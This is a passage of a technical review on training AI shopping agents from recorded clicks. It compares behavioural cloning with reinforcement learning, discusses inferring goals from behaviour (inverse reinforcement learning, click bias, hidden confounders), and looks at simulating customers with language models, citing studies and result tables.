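The rows on directions count correct steps. In every row, the model did worse after cloning than before it. The test prompts included the new card values and directions, so a model that used its instructions could have adapted. A shopping agent with the same fault might buy white shades when asked for grey ones, because every request in its training data was for white.

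Reinforcement learning also had limits. It improved performance on the card game under new values by only three or four percentage points, and the gain depended on letting the model check and revise its answer several times. It failed when the researchers skipped the initial cloning, because the model's rambling answers earned no useful rewards. It also could not restore performance on the new rules after too much cloning.

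### Prompts that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced this collapse and traced much of it to the training prompts. When every prompt states the rules in the same words, those words don't help the model predict the answer, so it can learn to ignore them. The study used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts called the moves up, down, left and right, and the test prompts renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. Success with the renamed moves typically rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero.

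To find out why, the researchers built a "fake" test. Its prompt asked for numbers, but the scoring program accepted only the original words. A model that followed the prompt would fail, yet a clone of Qwen2.5-7B solved 93% of the puzzles, close to its 98% under the ordinary prompt. The clone could solve the puzzles but did not follow the part of the instruction that had never varied.

The researchers then replaced the names of the moves with four random words in each training example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. In a separate change, they added worked reasoning, meaning that the clone learned to write out the steps of a solution before giving the answer. The table shows success rates for the Qwen model in Sokoban:

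| Training | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed prompts | 98% | 0% | 35% | 19% | 93% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
| Reasoning, fixed prompts | 100% | 22–80% | 57% | 28% | 3% |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 58% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief cloning | 90% | 55–76% | 36% | 10% | 0% |

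Varied prompts made the clone use the stated names for moves but did not help it with harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped with the harder puzzles but only partly with the renamed moves. In the card game, varied prompts raised success from 23% to 71% when the face cards all counted as 5, but only from 6% to 7% when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Worked reasoning with fixed prompts helped under both rules, with success rates of 90% and 86%. The clone had to read the new rule and calculate with unfamiliar numbers, and varied prompts taught it only to read the rule.

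The result with worked reasoning is weaker evidence for pure imitation than the result for varied prompts without reasoning. The reasoning came from another model that the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. The result without reasoning did not depend on such a model, because a search program supplied the correct Sokoban moves. That result is the clearest evidence in this dispute that changing the demonstrations can make a clone use its instructions.

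The comparison with reinforcement learning is less secure. In Sokoban, the model was rewarded for choosing the same move as the search program, so it did not learn from whether it solved the puzzle. The researchers also used the test scores to choose which version of each model to report, and they studied only two tasks and two base models.

Fixed prompts may cause similar trouble for agents. In a simulated household example from *AgentRefine* (2025), merely reordering the descriptions of the available actions changed the output of a model trained on agent trajectories. A shopping agent trained on one wording of requests and one set of button labels could be just as sensitive to changes in them.

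### Which methods the demonstrations cover

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave cloning too little data. Reinforcement learning generates several attempts at each question, but the cloned model usually sees one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other sets of questions, on subjects such as science and planning. The untrained model averaged 33.8 points out of 100, and reinforcement learning raised this to 43.8. The results for cloning depended on where the solutions came from and how many there were:

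| Source of the solutions | One per question | As many as reinforcement learning used |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The second column has about 15,000 solutions and the third about 138,000, including many with wrong final answers but mostly sound steps. Cloning on the best mixture matched reinforcement learning. Its 0.6-point lead is too small to show that it did better, since the standard errors are about 0.4 and exclude variation between training runs. The number of different solutions mattered more than the amount of computation, as repeating a smaller set gave worse results.

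Hou and colleagues think larger sets help because they include more of the rare methods. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, and it found 138, such as factoring and proof by contradiction. When they removed solutions that used rare methods and repeated the training, the new clone used those methods correctly 40 times on one test, down from 108.

They also prove a theorem about a much simpler model. Each question has K correct answers, and the prompt contains a separate cue for each one. Pretraining has already fixed the model's links between cues and answers. Training is a single step that changes only how strongly the model attends to each cue. In the demonstrations, one answer to each question is common and the others are rare.

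Under these assumptions, both cloning and reinforcement learning are nearly perfect on familiar prompts. Each test prompt contains only one of the K cues, so only one answer is correct. After reinforcement learning, the error on these prompts shrinks in proportion to 1/K³, whichever cue appears. Cloning does as well when the correct answer made up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations for its question, but it succeeds at most half the time when that share was 1/K or less. For K = 1,000, these thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%. However, the theorem applies as K grows large, and it does not cover shares between the two thresholds.

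The difference arises because cloning strengthens the model's attention to each cue according to how often that cue's answer appears. The reward in the theorem counts every correct answer equally, so reinforcement learning spreads attention evenly. A shopping agent might likewise have learned what "machine washable" means but give the words too little weight, because few recorded shoppers had to check whether an item was washable. More recordings would help if they contained more of these rare checks.

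The best training data in these experiments again came mostly from a model trained by reinforcement learning. The experiments show that imitation can pass on what such a model has learned, but people's clicks may contain less of that knowledge.

Filtering the training data may also narrow the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, proposes filtering the examples used for cloning. According to Hou and colleagues, it traces part of reinforcement learning's advantage to an implicit preference for examples of medium difficulty. In a shop, a similar filter might remove the sessions in which the match came first. But it would not have broken the tie in the original example, because the ten hard sessions were split evenly between patient and impatient shoppers.

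### Understanding from pretraining, operation from recordings

The theorem assumes that the model understands the cues, which is close to the weaker version of this view. Pretraining on text may already have taught a language model that grey is not white and that "66 x 66" is a size. The recordings would then teach it when to search, where the size menu is and how to place an order. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work on a model called LIMA that similarly describes supervised fine-tuning as a "format teacher", which adapts answers to a desired form using abilities the model already has.

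Some results from WebShop fit this account. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's success rate there rose from near zero to 34.4% after only 20 steps of reinforcement learning. That seems too little training for the model to learn what the requests mean, though it could be enough to learn the form of the commands and the order of the pages. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on only the easier WebShop tasks, and its average score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. Learning to operate the shop could explain much of this gain, but the model may also have become better at comparing products with requests.

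In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used cloning: they fine-tuned a model on a mixture of data that included self-generated WebShop attempts, without checking whether the attempts had succeeded. When they then trained the model on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, its WebShop success rate fell from 38.3% to 34.0%. Without the cloning stage, the rate fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. Since unchecked attempts were enough to protect the ability, Liu and colleagues suggest that exposure to how an environment works is what matters. But the cloned model did worse than the uncloned one on tasks that the mixture left out.

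Models can also lose the understanding they gained in pretraining. The clones in the study by Lin and colleagues followed the renamed moves early in training but not later. Chu and colleagues' model chose 80.8% of its steps correctly with the new directions before further cloning and 1.3% afterwards. The robot model π0 still followed the camera position despite extensive pretraining. So even if pretraining supplies the understanding, the recordings must be varied enough that cloning doesn't teach the model to ignore it.

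The two versions make different predictions:

| Test | If varied recordings teach the goal | If pretraining supplies the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same agent without language pretraining | With enough varied sessions, it still follows requests | It fails on requests with unfamiliar wording |
| Ask for a feature that no recorded shopper wanted | It tends to ignore the feature | It looks for the feature if it knows the word |
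| Add more sessions with the same kinds of request | Its choices improve little | It handles the pages better, but its choices improve little |
| Clone briefly on requests that are all alike | It ignores the request | It still follows new requests |

*WebShop* compares agents with and without pretraining, and a later section gives the results. In *OpenCUA*, agents improved with more human demonstrations, but a higher success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent has become better at choosing products or at using the pages.

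### From puzzles to purchases

Most of the evidence in the dispute over fine-tuning comes from games and arithmetic, where the goal stays the same from one task to the next. The cards must make 24 and the boxes must reach their targets, and only the rules, the names of the moves or the difficulty change. A shopping agent gets a new goal with every request. An agent that has learned to read new names for four moves in a game has shown that it uses its prompt. A shopping agent must do that too, but it must also weigh several requirements against a page of products, which is much harder.

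The demonstrations in these games also contain fewer mistakes. A search program finds a correct Sokoban move every time, whereas even the best human workers often missed a requirement in WebShop. As the 100-session example shows, varied data make an agent more likely to learn the goal only if the demonstrators mostly pursue it successfully.

Variety is also easier to produce in a game. A program can rename the moves and correct the recorded answers automatically. It can do something similar with a results page by shuffling the listings and moving the recorded click along with its product, which would stop the agent from relying on position. Changing "white" to "grey" in an instruction is harder, because a person or program must then work out which product is right. Organic sessions have no written instruction to vary.

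Xi and colleagues used a simulated shop, as did Liu and colleagues, but neither group compared reinforcement learning there with cloning on human trajectories. Their results show that language models can learn to shop well with fairly little training, but not how much of that ability the models could learn from recorded clicks alone.

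## The view that clicks alone cannot determine the goal

Varied recordings can teach a clone to use its instruction, but organic sessions have no instruction, so the clone would have to infer the goal from the clicks. On this view it cannot, because several goals usually fit the same clicks. The shopper must state the goal, the agent must ask for it, or the agent's designers must add assumptions about how people shop.

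### One shirt, several goals

Suppose someone searches for a shirt. The first listing is also the cheapest, at $15, and comes in several colours. The shopper opens it, chooses blue and buys it. Another shop sells a white shirt for $12, a green one for $16, a blue one for $18, and a grey one with the best reviews for $25. The recorded clicks fit at least five accounts of the shopper, and most of these call for different purchases in the other shop:

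| What the shopper wanted | How they went about it | Right purchase in the other shop |
|---|---|---|
| The cheapest shirt | Compared every price | White, $12 |
| A blue shirt under $20 | Checked the colour and price | Blue, $18 |
| A green shirt | Picked the wrong colour from the menu | Green, $16 |
| The shirt with the best reviews | Bought the first listing without reading any | Grey, $25 |
| A blue shirt for a friend | Checked the friend's size | Blue, $18, in the friend's size |

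The cloning loss is the same whichever explanation of the shopper's choice is true. Watching the shopper in the other shop would help distinguish the explanations, since someone who buys the cheaper white shirt there probably cares more about price than colour. It is harder to tell whether a shopper is making a mistake. Someone who always buys the first listing may be content with it, or may want something better and never look for it.

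### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers study a formal version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, which is a score for each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) instead assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for the reward it maximised. A shopping agent that knew the shopper's reward could work out how to earn it in an unfamiliar shop without copying the original clicks.

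Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero for every action on every page. Every session then totals zero, whether the shopper buys the blue shirt, buys nothing or clicks at random. All behaviour is therefore optimal, so the zero reward is consistent with any recorded clicks, but it gives an agent no reason to prefer one shirt to another.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, for which the margin is always zero. However, they describe the method as a heuristic. It also can't show whether colour or price mattered to a shopper if the blue shirts they bought were always the cheapest too.

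### Separating wants from mistakes

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. If the shopper never made mistakes, observing them in enough different shops could resolve most of the remaining ambiguity. But people do make mistakes, and these create an ambiguity that further observation cannot remove, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

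They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward, which represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes the person's skills, biases and lapses. A pair is compatible with the behaviour π if

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. The shopper in the example might have wanted a kettle but had a planner that buys blue shirts regardless. More recordings would not rule this out, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

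These pairs all produce the same clicks:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Follows a fixed routine |
| One point for each action the person actually takes | Always takes the action with the most points |
| Minus one point for each of those actions | Always takes the action with the fewest points |
| High for a suitable blue shirt | Usually careful, sometimes impatient |
| The exact opposite of the previous reward | Treats every reward as its opposite, then acts like the previous planner |

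Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the fourth pair, though most people would choose it and might justify it as the simplest explanation. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the first three pairs contain little else. A realistic account must also specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't be used to tell a goal from its opposite.

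The results about the first three pairs and the reversed pair hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. But the claim that a realistic account is more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence such as the variation in how people judge one another's rationality.

People still infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. A shopping agent's designers could build in similar assumptions, for example that people rarely want the opposite of what they buy.

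An agent that only predicts clicks doesn't need to choose between the pairs. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, makes a similar point that if two theories always predict the same thing, either can be used for prediction. The choice matters when the agent is meant to do better than the shopper. In the earlier example of 100 sessions, five shoppers clicked the first listing although a better match was further down. Searching further would waste their time if they were content with that listing, but it is the reason to have an agent if they were merely impatient.

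### How ranking affects people's clicks

Search engine researchers have measured one part of this ambiguity. For Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, students answered ten questions with Google while equipment tracked their eyes. They looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. This might have been because the first result was usually better, so in a second experiment the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some participants. Judges compared the results' summaries separately. When participants clicked only one of the top two results, their choices were:

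| Ranking | Result the judges preferred | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's order | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's order | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Even when the judges preferred the second result, most clicks went to the first. The numbers are small, but people seem to have trusted both the search engine's order and their own reading of the summaries.

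Relevance also affected which results people clicked. When the researchers reversed the whole list, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But people settled for less relevant results than they did under the other rankings, so the meaning of a click depends on what else was on the page.

Joachims and colleagues found that clicks are more reliable as comparisons between results. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably prefer the third. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges' about 81% of the time in the first experiment, while the judges agreed with each other about 90% of the time. A click on the first result gives no such comparison, because the person skipped nothing above it. A shopping log in which most people click the first listing therefore contains less information about their preferences than its size suggests.

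Statistical models of clicks try to separate the two influences. Bruun (2020), in *User-click Modelling for Predicting Purchase Intent*, describes a common one:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(attracted)

The probability that someone examines an item depends on its position, and the probability that it attracts them depends on the item and the search. A click rate of 12% could mean that 60% of people looked at a product and 20% of those liked it, or that 20% looked and 60% of those liked it. Showing the same product in several positions can help to separate the two probabilities, but only if position has no effect on appeal, as the model assumes. Joachims and colleagues' findings cast doubt on that assumption, since people favoured the first of two search results that they had looked at almost equally often.

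### What the shopper knows and the log omits

A shopper may choose blue because it is a friend's favourite colour or because of a past bad purchase, and neither reason appears in the log. A clone trained on that log can then at best learn how often shoppers chose blue in similar situations.

The clone can also treat its own choices as evidence about the hidden facts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega and colleagues, 2021) calls this a delusion. In the recordings, a shopper who opens a blue shirt often has a reason to want blue. A clone may open one by chance and then, because that action is now in its history, continue as if the shopper wanted blue.

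Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, demonstrate the problem with a game that Ortega and colleagues devised. One of five levers is correct in each round, and the expert knows which. After each pull, the player receives a "right" or "wrong" signal, which is sometimes false. A clone that has learned from the expert's games starts with no idea which lever is correct, so it pulls one at random. It then estimates the probability that each lever c is the correct one from

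P(c | history) ∝ ∏ P(expert pulls aᵢ | c) × P(signalᵢ | aᵢ, c)

Here aᵢ is the lever pulled at step i, ∏ multiplies the terms for all the steps so far, and ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to one. The expression is correct for the expert's games, but the first factor should be left out for the clone's own games, because the clone chose the lever without the expert's knowledge.

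For example, suppose that the expert pulls a wrong lever 4% of the time and the signal is false 20% of the time. The clone pulls a lever and receives the signal "wrong". Without the first factor, the probability that this lever is correct falls from 20% to about 6%. With it, the probability rises to about 86%, because the expert rarely pulls a wrong lever and the clone treats its own pull as the expert's. Further "wrong" signals from the same lever raise the probability even more. The signal would have to be false less than about 1% of the time for another lever to become more likely.

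In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, the clone sometimes matched the expert, but a small change in either error rate could make it fail. When it failed, it repeated its first choice and was right in only one game in five, even after 2,000 pulls. A learner that did not treat its own pulls as evidence matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information. The researchers also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew from the start. Giving the clone its last five steps made it perform sharply worse, but this did not happen with DAgger, in which the expert corrects the learner's own attempts.

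This is another cause of the repetition that Wen and colleagues found in their copycat agents. Swamy and colleagues argue that only interaction with the environment can reliably prevent it. But interaction helps only if the environment eventually reveals the missing fact. When the signal was false exactly half the time, it carried no information, and no method could find the correct lever. A shop's pages also don't show a friend's favourite colour, so an agent could practise there indefinitely without learning it.

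Added assumptions can recover part of what the log omits. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska's *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes facts that only the expert knew from disturbances that nobody knew about at the time. When an airline sets fares, for example, its experts may know about an upcoming event that is missing from the data, and unexpected changes in operating costs also affect the price. The expert's policy is generally impossible to identify from such data without further assumptions. The researchers assume that disturbances at distant times are independent and that each one simply adds to the expert's intended action. They can then learn the best policy that relies on the recorded history, but they cannot recover the hidden facts. The assumption that disturbances add to actions suits a fare better than a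 choice between five shirts.

### Demonstrators who know less

Demonstrators who know too much about a task can also be poor teachers. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from the demonstrators but kept the full view in the recordings. The demonstrators then had to explore, and the researchers expected an agent trained to imitate them to learn a way of exploring that would also work on new tasks.

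In a maze game, ordinary demonstrators saw the whole maze and could follow the shortest path, while blindfolded ones saw only the area around their character. Each group completed 200 mazes, 20 times each, and the researchers trained a model, or clone, to imitate each group. Both clones came close to the maximum score on these mazes. On new mazes, the clone of the blindfolded demonstrators improved as training continued, while the clone of the ordinary ones got slightly worse. The blindfolded demonstrators took nearly twice as many steps, about 52 per maze against 29, so their clone had more steps to learn from. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers gave the ordinary clone enough extra demonstrations to match the number of steps, but it still did poorly on new mazes.

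They also taught a robot arm to push pegs into holes of matching shape. The table shows results for clones trained on a square and a star. One demonstrator saw images in which software had masked the shape of the hole, and others saw images with random noise:

| Demonstrator's view | Demonstrator's success | Square | Star | Plus sign (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
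| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |

The masked demonstrator had to feel for the right position, and the clone could use the same method on unfamiliar shapes. With heavy noise, even the demonstrator often failed, and most of the benefit disappeared. The mask therefore has to hide enough to force exploration without making the task too hard, and each kind of task may need a different mask.

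Zisselman and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem that bounds the clone's shortfall. One term in the bound is proportional to √(I/m), where I measures how much information about the particular task shapes the demonstrator's choices, and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. This gain has no drawback only if blindfolded people still complete the tasks.

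The goal in these experiments stayed the same and was visible to the clone, so the results show how to teach a better way of searching but not how to infer a hidden goal. A shopping version might hide brand names from the demonstrators, who would then have to open product pages and compare the details with the request. Hiding the request would only lead them to buy the wrong products. The results also suggest that loyal customers may be poor demonstrators for a general agent, because going straight to a familiar brand leaves few clicks that show how to choose a shirt.

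### Reading goals from recordings

The impossibility results still allow some goals to be more plausible than others, and in practice people can often tell what someone was trying to do. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with recordings of people carrying out written instructions on websites and Android phones. People and models saw the recordings without the instructions and wrote down what they thought the goal was. A description counted as a match if completing the task it described would also complete the original task, and vice versa.

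| Who described the goal | Matches, websites | Matches, phones |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 59% |

Much stronger models have since replaced the two in the table, whose scores are now mainly of historical interest. The human scores better indicate how much the recordings reveal, though they come from only two people, who each described 50 recordings of each kind.

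Many of the errors were about how specific the goal was. A booking at a sushi restaurant might fulfil a request for that restaurant, for any sushi, or for any restaurant in the area. In another case, the instruction was to turn on the Wi-Fi, which was already on. The recording had no click that changed it, so people described the goal as viewing the Wi-Fi settings. On the phone recordings, the two people's descriptions matched each other 94% of the time but matched the instructions only 76% of the time. They evidently shared assumptions about what the clicks meant, as Armstrong and Mindermann would predict, but those assumptions were sometimes wrong.

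The study also makes the problem easier by assuming that each recorded shopper achieved their goal. In the shirt example, this rules out the possibility that the shopper wanted a green shirt, but not that they wanted the cheapest one. In organic sessions, shoppers may not have achieved their goals. Clicks may still reveal whether someone will buy at all. Bruun found that clicks on an insurer's website predicted purchases better than customers' demographic details did. But an agent also needs to know which product to buy.

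### Learning from purchases and follow-up messages

A shopping agent that talks to its users can draw on more than their clicks. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com, to train a language model, Qwen3-8B, in two stages. The first stage used reinforcement learning on about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase. The model ranked the available products and received a higher reward the closer to the top it placed the one the user had bought.

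The second stage used what people said after receiving a recommendation. If a user replied that a shirt was too formal, for example, a copy of the model saw this reply and used it to judge, word by word, a new answer that the model had written without seeing it. Training moved the model towards the copy's judgements, so that it would learn to anticipate such objections. The table shows the results on separate test data:

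| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Problem in the follow-up resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 55% |
| Imitating good replies from the logs | 29% | 41% |
| Purchases only | 41% | 57% |
| Follow-up messages only | 28% | 60% |
| Purchases, then messages | 42% | 60% |

Training on purchases mainly improved the model's ranking of products, while training on messages mainly improved its replies. In one session, a user asked for a birthday present for a friend. The untrained model put four skincare products at the top of its list and left out the user's eventual purchase, a box of preserved roses. After both stages of training, the model ranked the roses first out of 56 products. It had learned something about what people buy as presents, but it still had no information about this friend.

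The imitation model was trained to copy the assistant's earlier replies, not shoppers' actions, and the logs did not include the reasoning behind those replies. Its poor result is therefore not a fair test of behavioural cloning from clicks. Zhang and colleagues think the model did poorly because it lost its habit of reasoning.

The successful methods also depend on assumptions about users. Ranking the purchased product highly is a good aim only if people bought what they wanted, but the assistant's original recommendations may have influenced their choices. If a user left without replying or buying, the researchers could treat this as a rejection, although the user might have been interrupted. Another language model classified the messages and judged whether new replies resolved the problems, so the second column of results depends on how that model interpreted users' messages.

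### What an instruction leaves open

A written instruction removes much of the ambiguity in the clicks. "Buy a blue shirt for under $20" rules out the possibility that the shopper wanted a green shirt or simply the lowest price. In a test like WebShop, which checks only the stated requirements, the instruction removes the remaining ambiguity by definition. A real shopper may still reject a shirt that passes the test because its fabric itches or because it will arrive too late for a friend's birthday.

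Of the 8,249 examples of useful feedback in the JD.com data, the classifying model put 66% in a category for requirements that users had not stated but that the assistant could have inferred from their profile, the conversation or common sense. Only 8% were complaints that the assistant had ignored something already stated. These figures exclude satisfied users and those who changed the subject, so they don't show how often requests in general are incomplete. But they suggest that failed recommendations often miss a requirement that the user never stated.

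Many of those requirements remained hard to infer. After both stages of training, the model resolved 53% of the problems in this category, up from 46% before training. It could also use a profile of the user and a record of their past shopping, which an agent trained on anonymous click logs would lack.

Some missing requirements depend on facts that are not in any record, so the agent has to ask about them. A question is most useful when the plausible goals lead to different purchases. In the second shirt shop, asking whether the shirt has to be blue would help the agent choose between the $12 and $18 shirts. If the blue shirt were also the cheapest, the answer would not affect that choice, but the agent might still need to ask whose size to buy.

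## The view that human behaviour is itself the target

Some researchers train agents to imitate shoppers so that the agents can stand in for customers. A shop could use them to test a recommendation system, or to try out a new page design before real customers see it. The agents should therefore hesitate, mistype searches and leave without buying about as often as people do. On this view, it matters little that clicks leave the shopper's goal uncertain, because the agent only has to reproduce the clicks.

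### A simulated shopper and a shopping assistant

A simulated shopper and a shopping assistant can learn from the same recordings, but the same behaviour can be right for one and wrong for the other:

| What the shopper did | What a simulated shopper should do | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt a search | Misspell searches about as often | Spell the search correctly |
| Clicked the first listing when a better match was lower down | Do so about as often | Find the match |
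| Bought shades of the wrong width | Occasionally make the same mistake | Buy the right width |
| Left without buying | Leave about as often | Find a suitable product or report that there is none |

In the earlier example of 100 sessions, the policy that copied the mixture of patient and impatient shoppers bought the wrong product about five times. Those purchases are failures for an assistant, but a simulated shopper should make them. The cloning loss suits a simulator because it is lowest when the model gives each action the same probability that shoppers do.

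Next-action accuracy is a less suitable measure when the goal is to simulate human behaviour. Suppose shoppers have a 10% chance of leaving at every step, and nothing on the page shows when they will leave. A model that never predicts an exit is right about this 90% of the time, which is the best possible score, but its sessions would never end. A model that leaves at random 10% of the time is right at only 82% of steps (0.9² + 0.1²), but its sessions have the right average length. A better simulator can therefore have lower accuracy, so researchers also need to compare whole sessions.

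### Predicting Amazon customers

In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict what real customers do next. Their dataset, ShopCART, consists of the 31,865 organic sessions mentioned earlier, which contain 230,965 actions by 3,526 Amazon customers. In 27,433 sessions (86%), the customer left without buying. At each step, the model received a simplified text version of the page and the session's history, and had to click something, submit a search or leave.

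As in *OPERA*, only an exact match with the customer's action counted as correct. The researchers calculated accuracy for each session and then averaged across sessions, so longer sessions did not count more.

They also tested whether the model could predict how a session ended, given everything up to the last step. Accuracy would be misleading here, since a program that always predicted an exit would be right 86% of the time without ever identifying a buyer. They used the F1 score instead:

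F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the F1 score is calculated for purchases, precision is the share of predicted purchases that happened, and recall is the share of real purchases that the model predicted. Always predicting an exit gives an F1 of zero. Always predicting a purchase gives a recall of 100% but a precision of 14%, so its F1 is about 24%.

| Model | Next actions predicted | F1 for purchase or exit |
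|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.86% | 20.01% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, prompted | 11.69% | 18.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.25% | 11.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions | 16.67% | 26.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions and rationales | 17.26% | 33.86% |

A small fine-tuned model did better than much larger models that had only a prompt. If the test sessions had the usual share of purchases, DeepSeek-R1 predicted outcomes less well than a program that always predicted a purchase. A model could do worse than that program because it could also choose a different action at the last step, such as another search.

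The rationales added little to next-action accuracy but raised the F1 score by seven points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the customers, wrote them afterwards from the page and the recorded action, guided by examples of real customers thinking aloud. Lu and colleagues intended them to improve predictions, not to reproduce what customers thought, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned why people bought. Rationales can also help agents built to complete tasks, as a later section discusses.

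The prompted models bought more often than customers did. They also overused filters and tended to keep their first search, whereas customers searched 2.82 times per session on average, more than seven times as often as they used a filter. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because developers train and test language models on completing tasks, which in a shop means making a purchase, but they did not test this explanation. An assistant asked to buy something should normally finish with a purchase, so the tendency to buy could be useful there. Some of the customers who left without buying may have got what they came for, such as a price.

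### A corrected search

One customer searched for "tee conector" and then for "tee connector". The fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the second search exactly, while Claude predicted a click on a product labelled "spalolen_30_pack". Another customer searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". Qwen again predicted the second search, while Claude predicted a click on a product labelled "disney_gift_card". Exact matching counts both of Claude's predictions as errors, although the second product seems to be what the customer was looking for.

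Qwen may have inferred that the customer wanted a T-shaped pipe fitting, but it could have made the same prediction by learning that people often retype misspelt searches and using the correct spelling from its pretraining. Learning only that habit would be useful in a simulator, but an assistant also has to determine whether the results already contain the right part.

A test could use a misspelling whose correction depends on the shopper's goal. After a shopper has looked at cacti, "desert plats" probably means "desert plants", but after crockery it probably means "dessert plates". A model that changes its correction according to the earlier pages is using evidence about what the shopper wants, while one that makes the same correction in both cases has learned about spelling.

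### Shoppers' reasons and profiles

*OPERA* adds information about the shoppers themselves. After certain actions, such as a click on "add to cart", the plugin built by Wang and colleagues had an 8% chance of prompting the shopper to explain why they had taken that action. Participants also completed a survey about their background, personality and shopping habits, and could give an interview.

These sessions differ somewhat from ordinary shopping because participants earned $5 for each week in which they completed a purchase session and gave at least two explanations. About 60% of the sessions in the cleaned data end in a purchase, compared with 14% in the Amazon study. The payments may have contributed to the difference, and so may *OPERA*'s broader definition of a purchase, which includes adding a product to the cart.

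Prompted models predicted fewer exits than the 40 in the test set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 predicted none, and DeepSeek-R1 got one right. GPT-4.1 predicted 29, but only five came at the right moment. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on *OPERA*, its next-action accuracy rose from 4.1% to 32.0%, and to 35.1% with rationales.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer-R1*, used the survey and interview answers as a profile, or persona, of each shopper. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by cloning and then by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the predicted action matched the recorded one, so reinforcement learning still trained the model to imitate shoppers, not to buy the right product.

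| Training and profile | Next actions predicted | F1 for purchase or exit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only, correct profile | 24.7% | 40.5% |
| Cloning then rewards, correct profile | 39.6% | 79.5% |
| Cloning then rewards, no profile | 37.8% | 59.7% |
| Cloning then rewards, shuffled profiles | 28.9% | 48.4% |

The F1 scores here average the scores for purchases and exits, weighted by how common each is, so they are not comparable with those from the Amazon study.

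Removing the profile lowered next-action accuracy by less than two points but lowered F1 by almost 20 points. The profile therefore mainly helped the model predict whether someone would buy. Shuffling the profiles reduced performance more than removing them did, which confirms that the model relied on them.

This is weak evidence that the model inferred what a shopper wanted that day. A profile records lasting habits, such as price sensitivity or browsing for fun, and someone who browses for fun may often leave without buying, whatever the product. The data came from only 49 people. If the training data included other sessions by the same person, the profile could identify that person, and the model could base its predictions on how often they buy.

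### Rewards and the mix of actions

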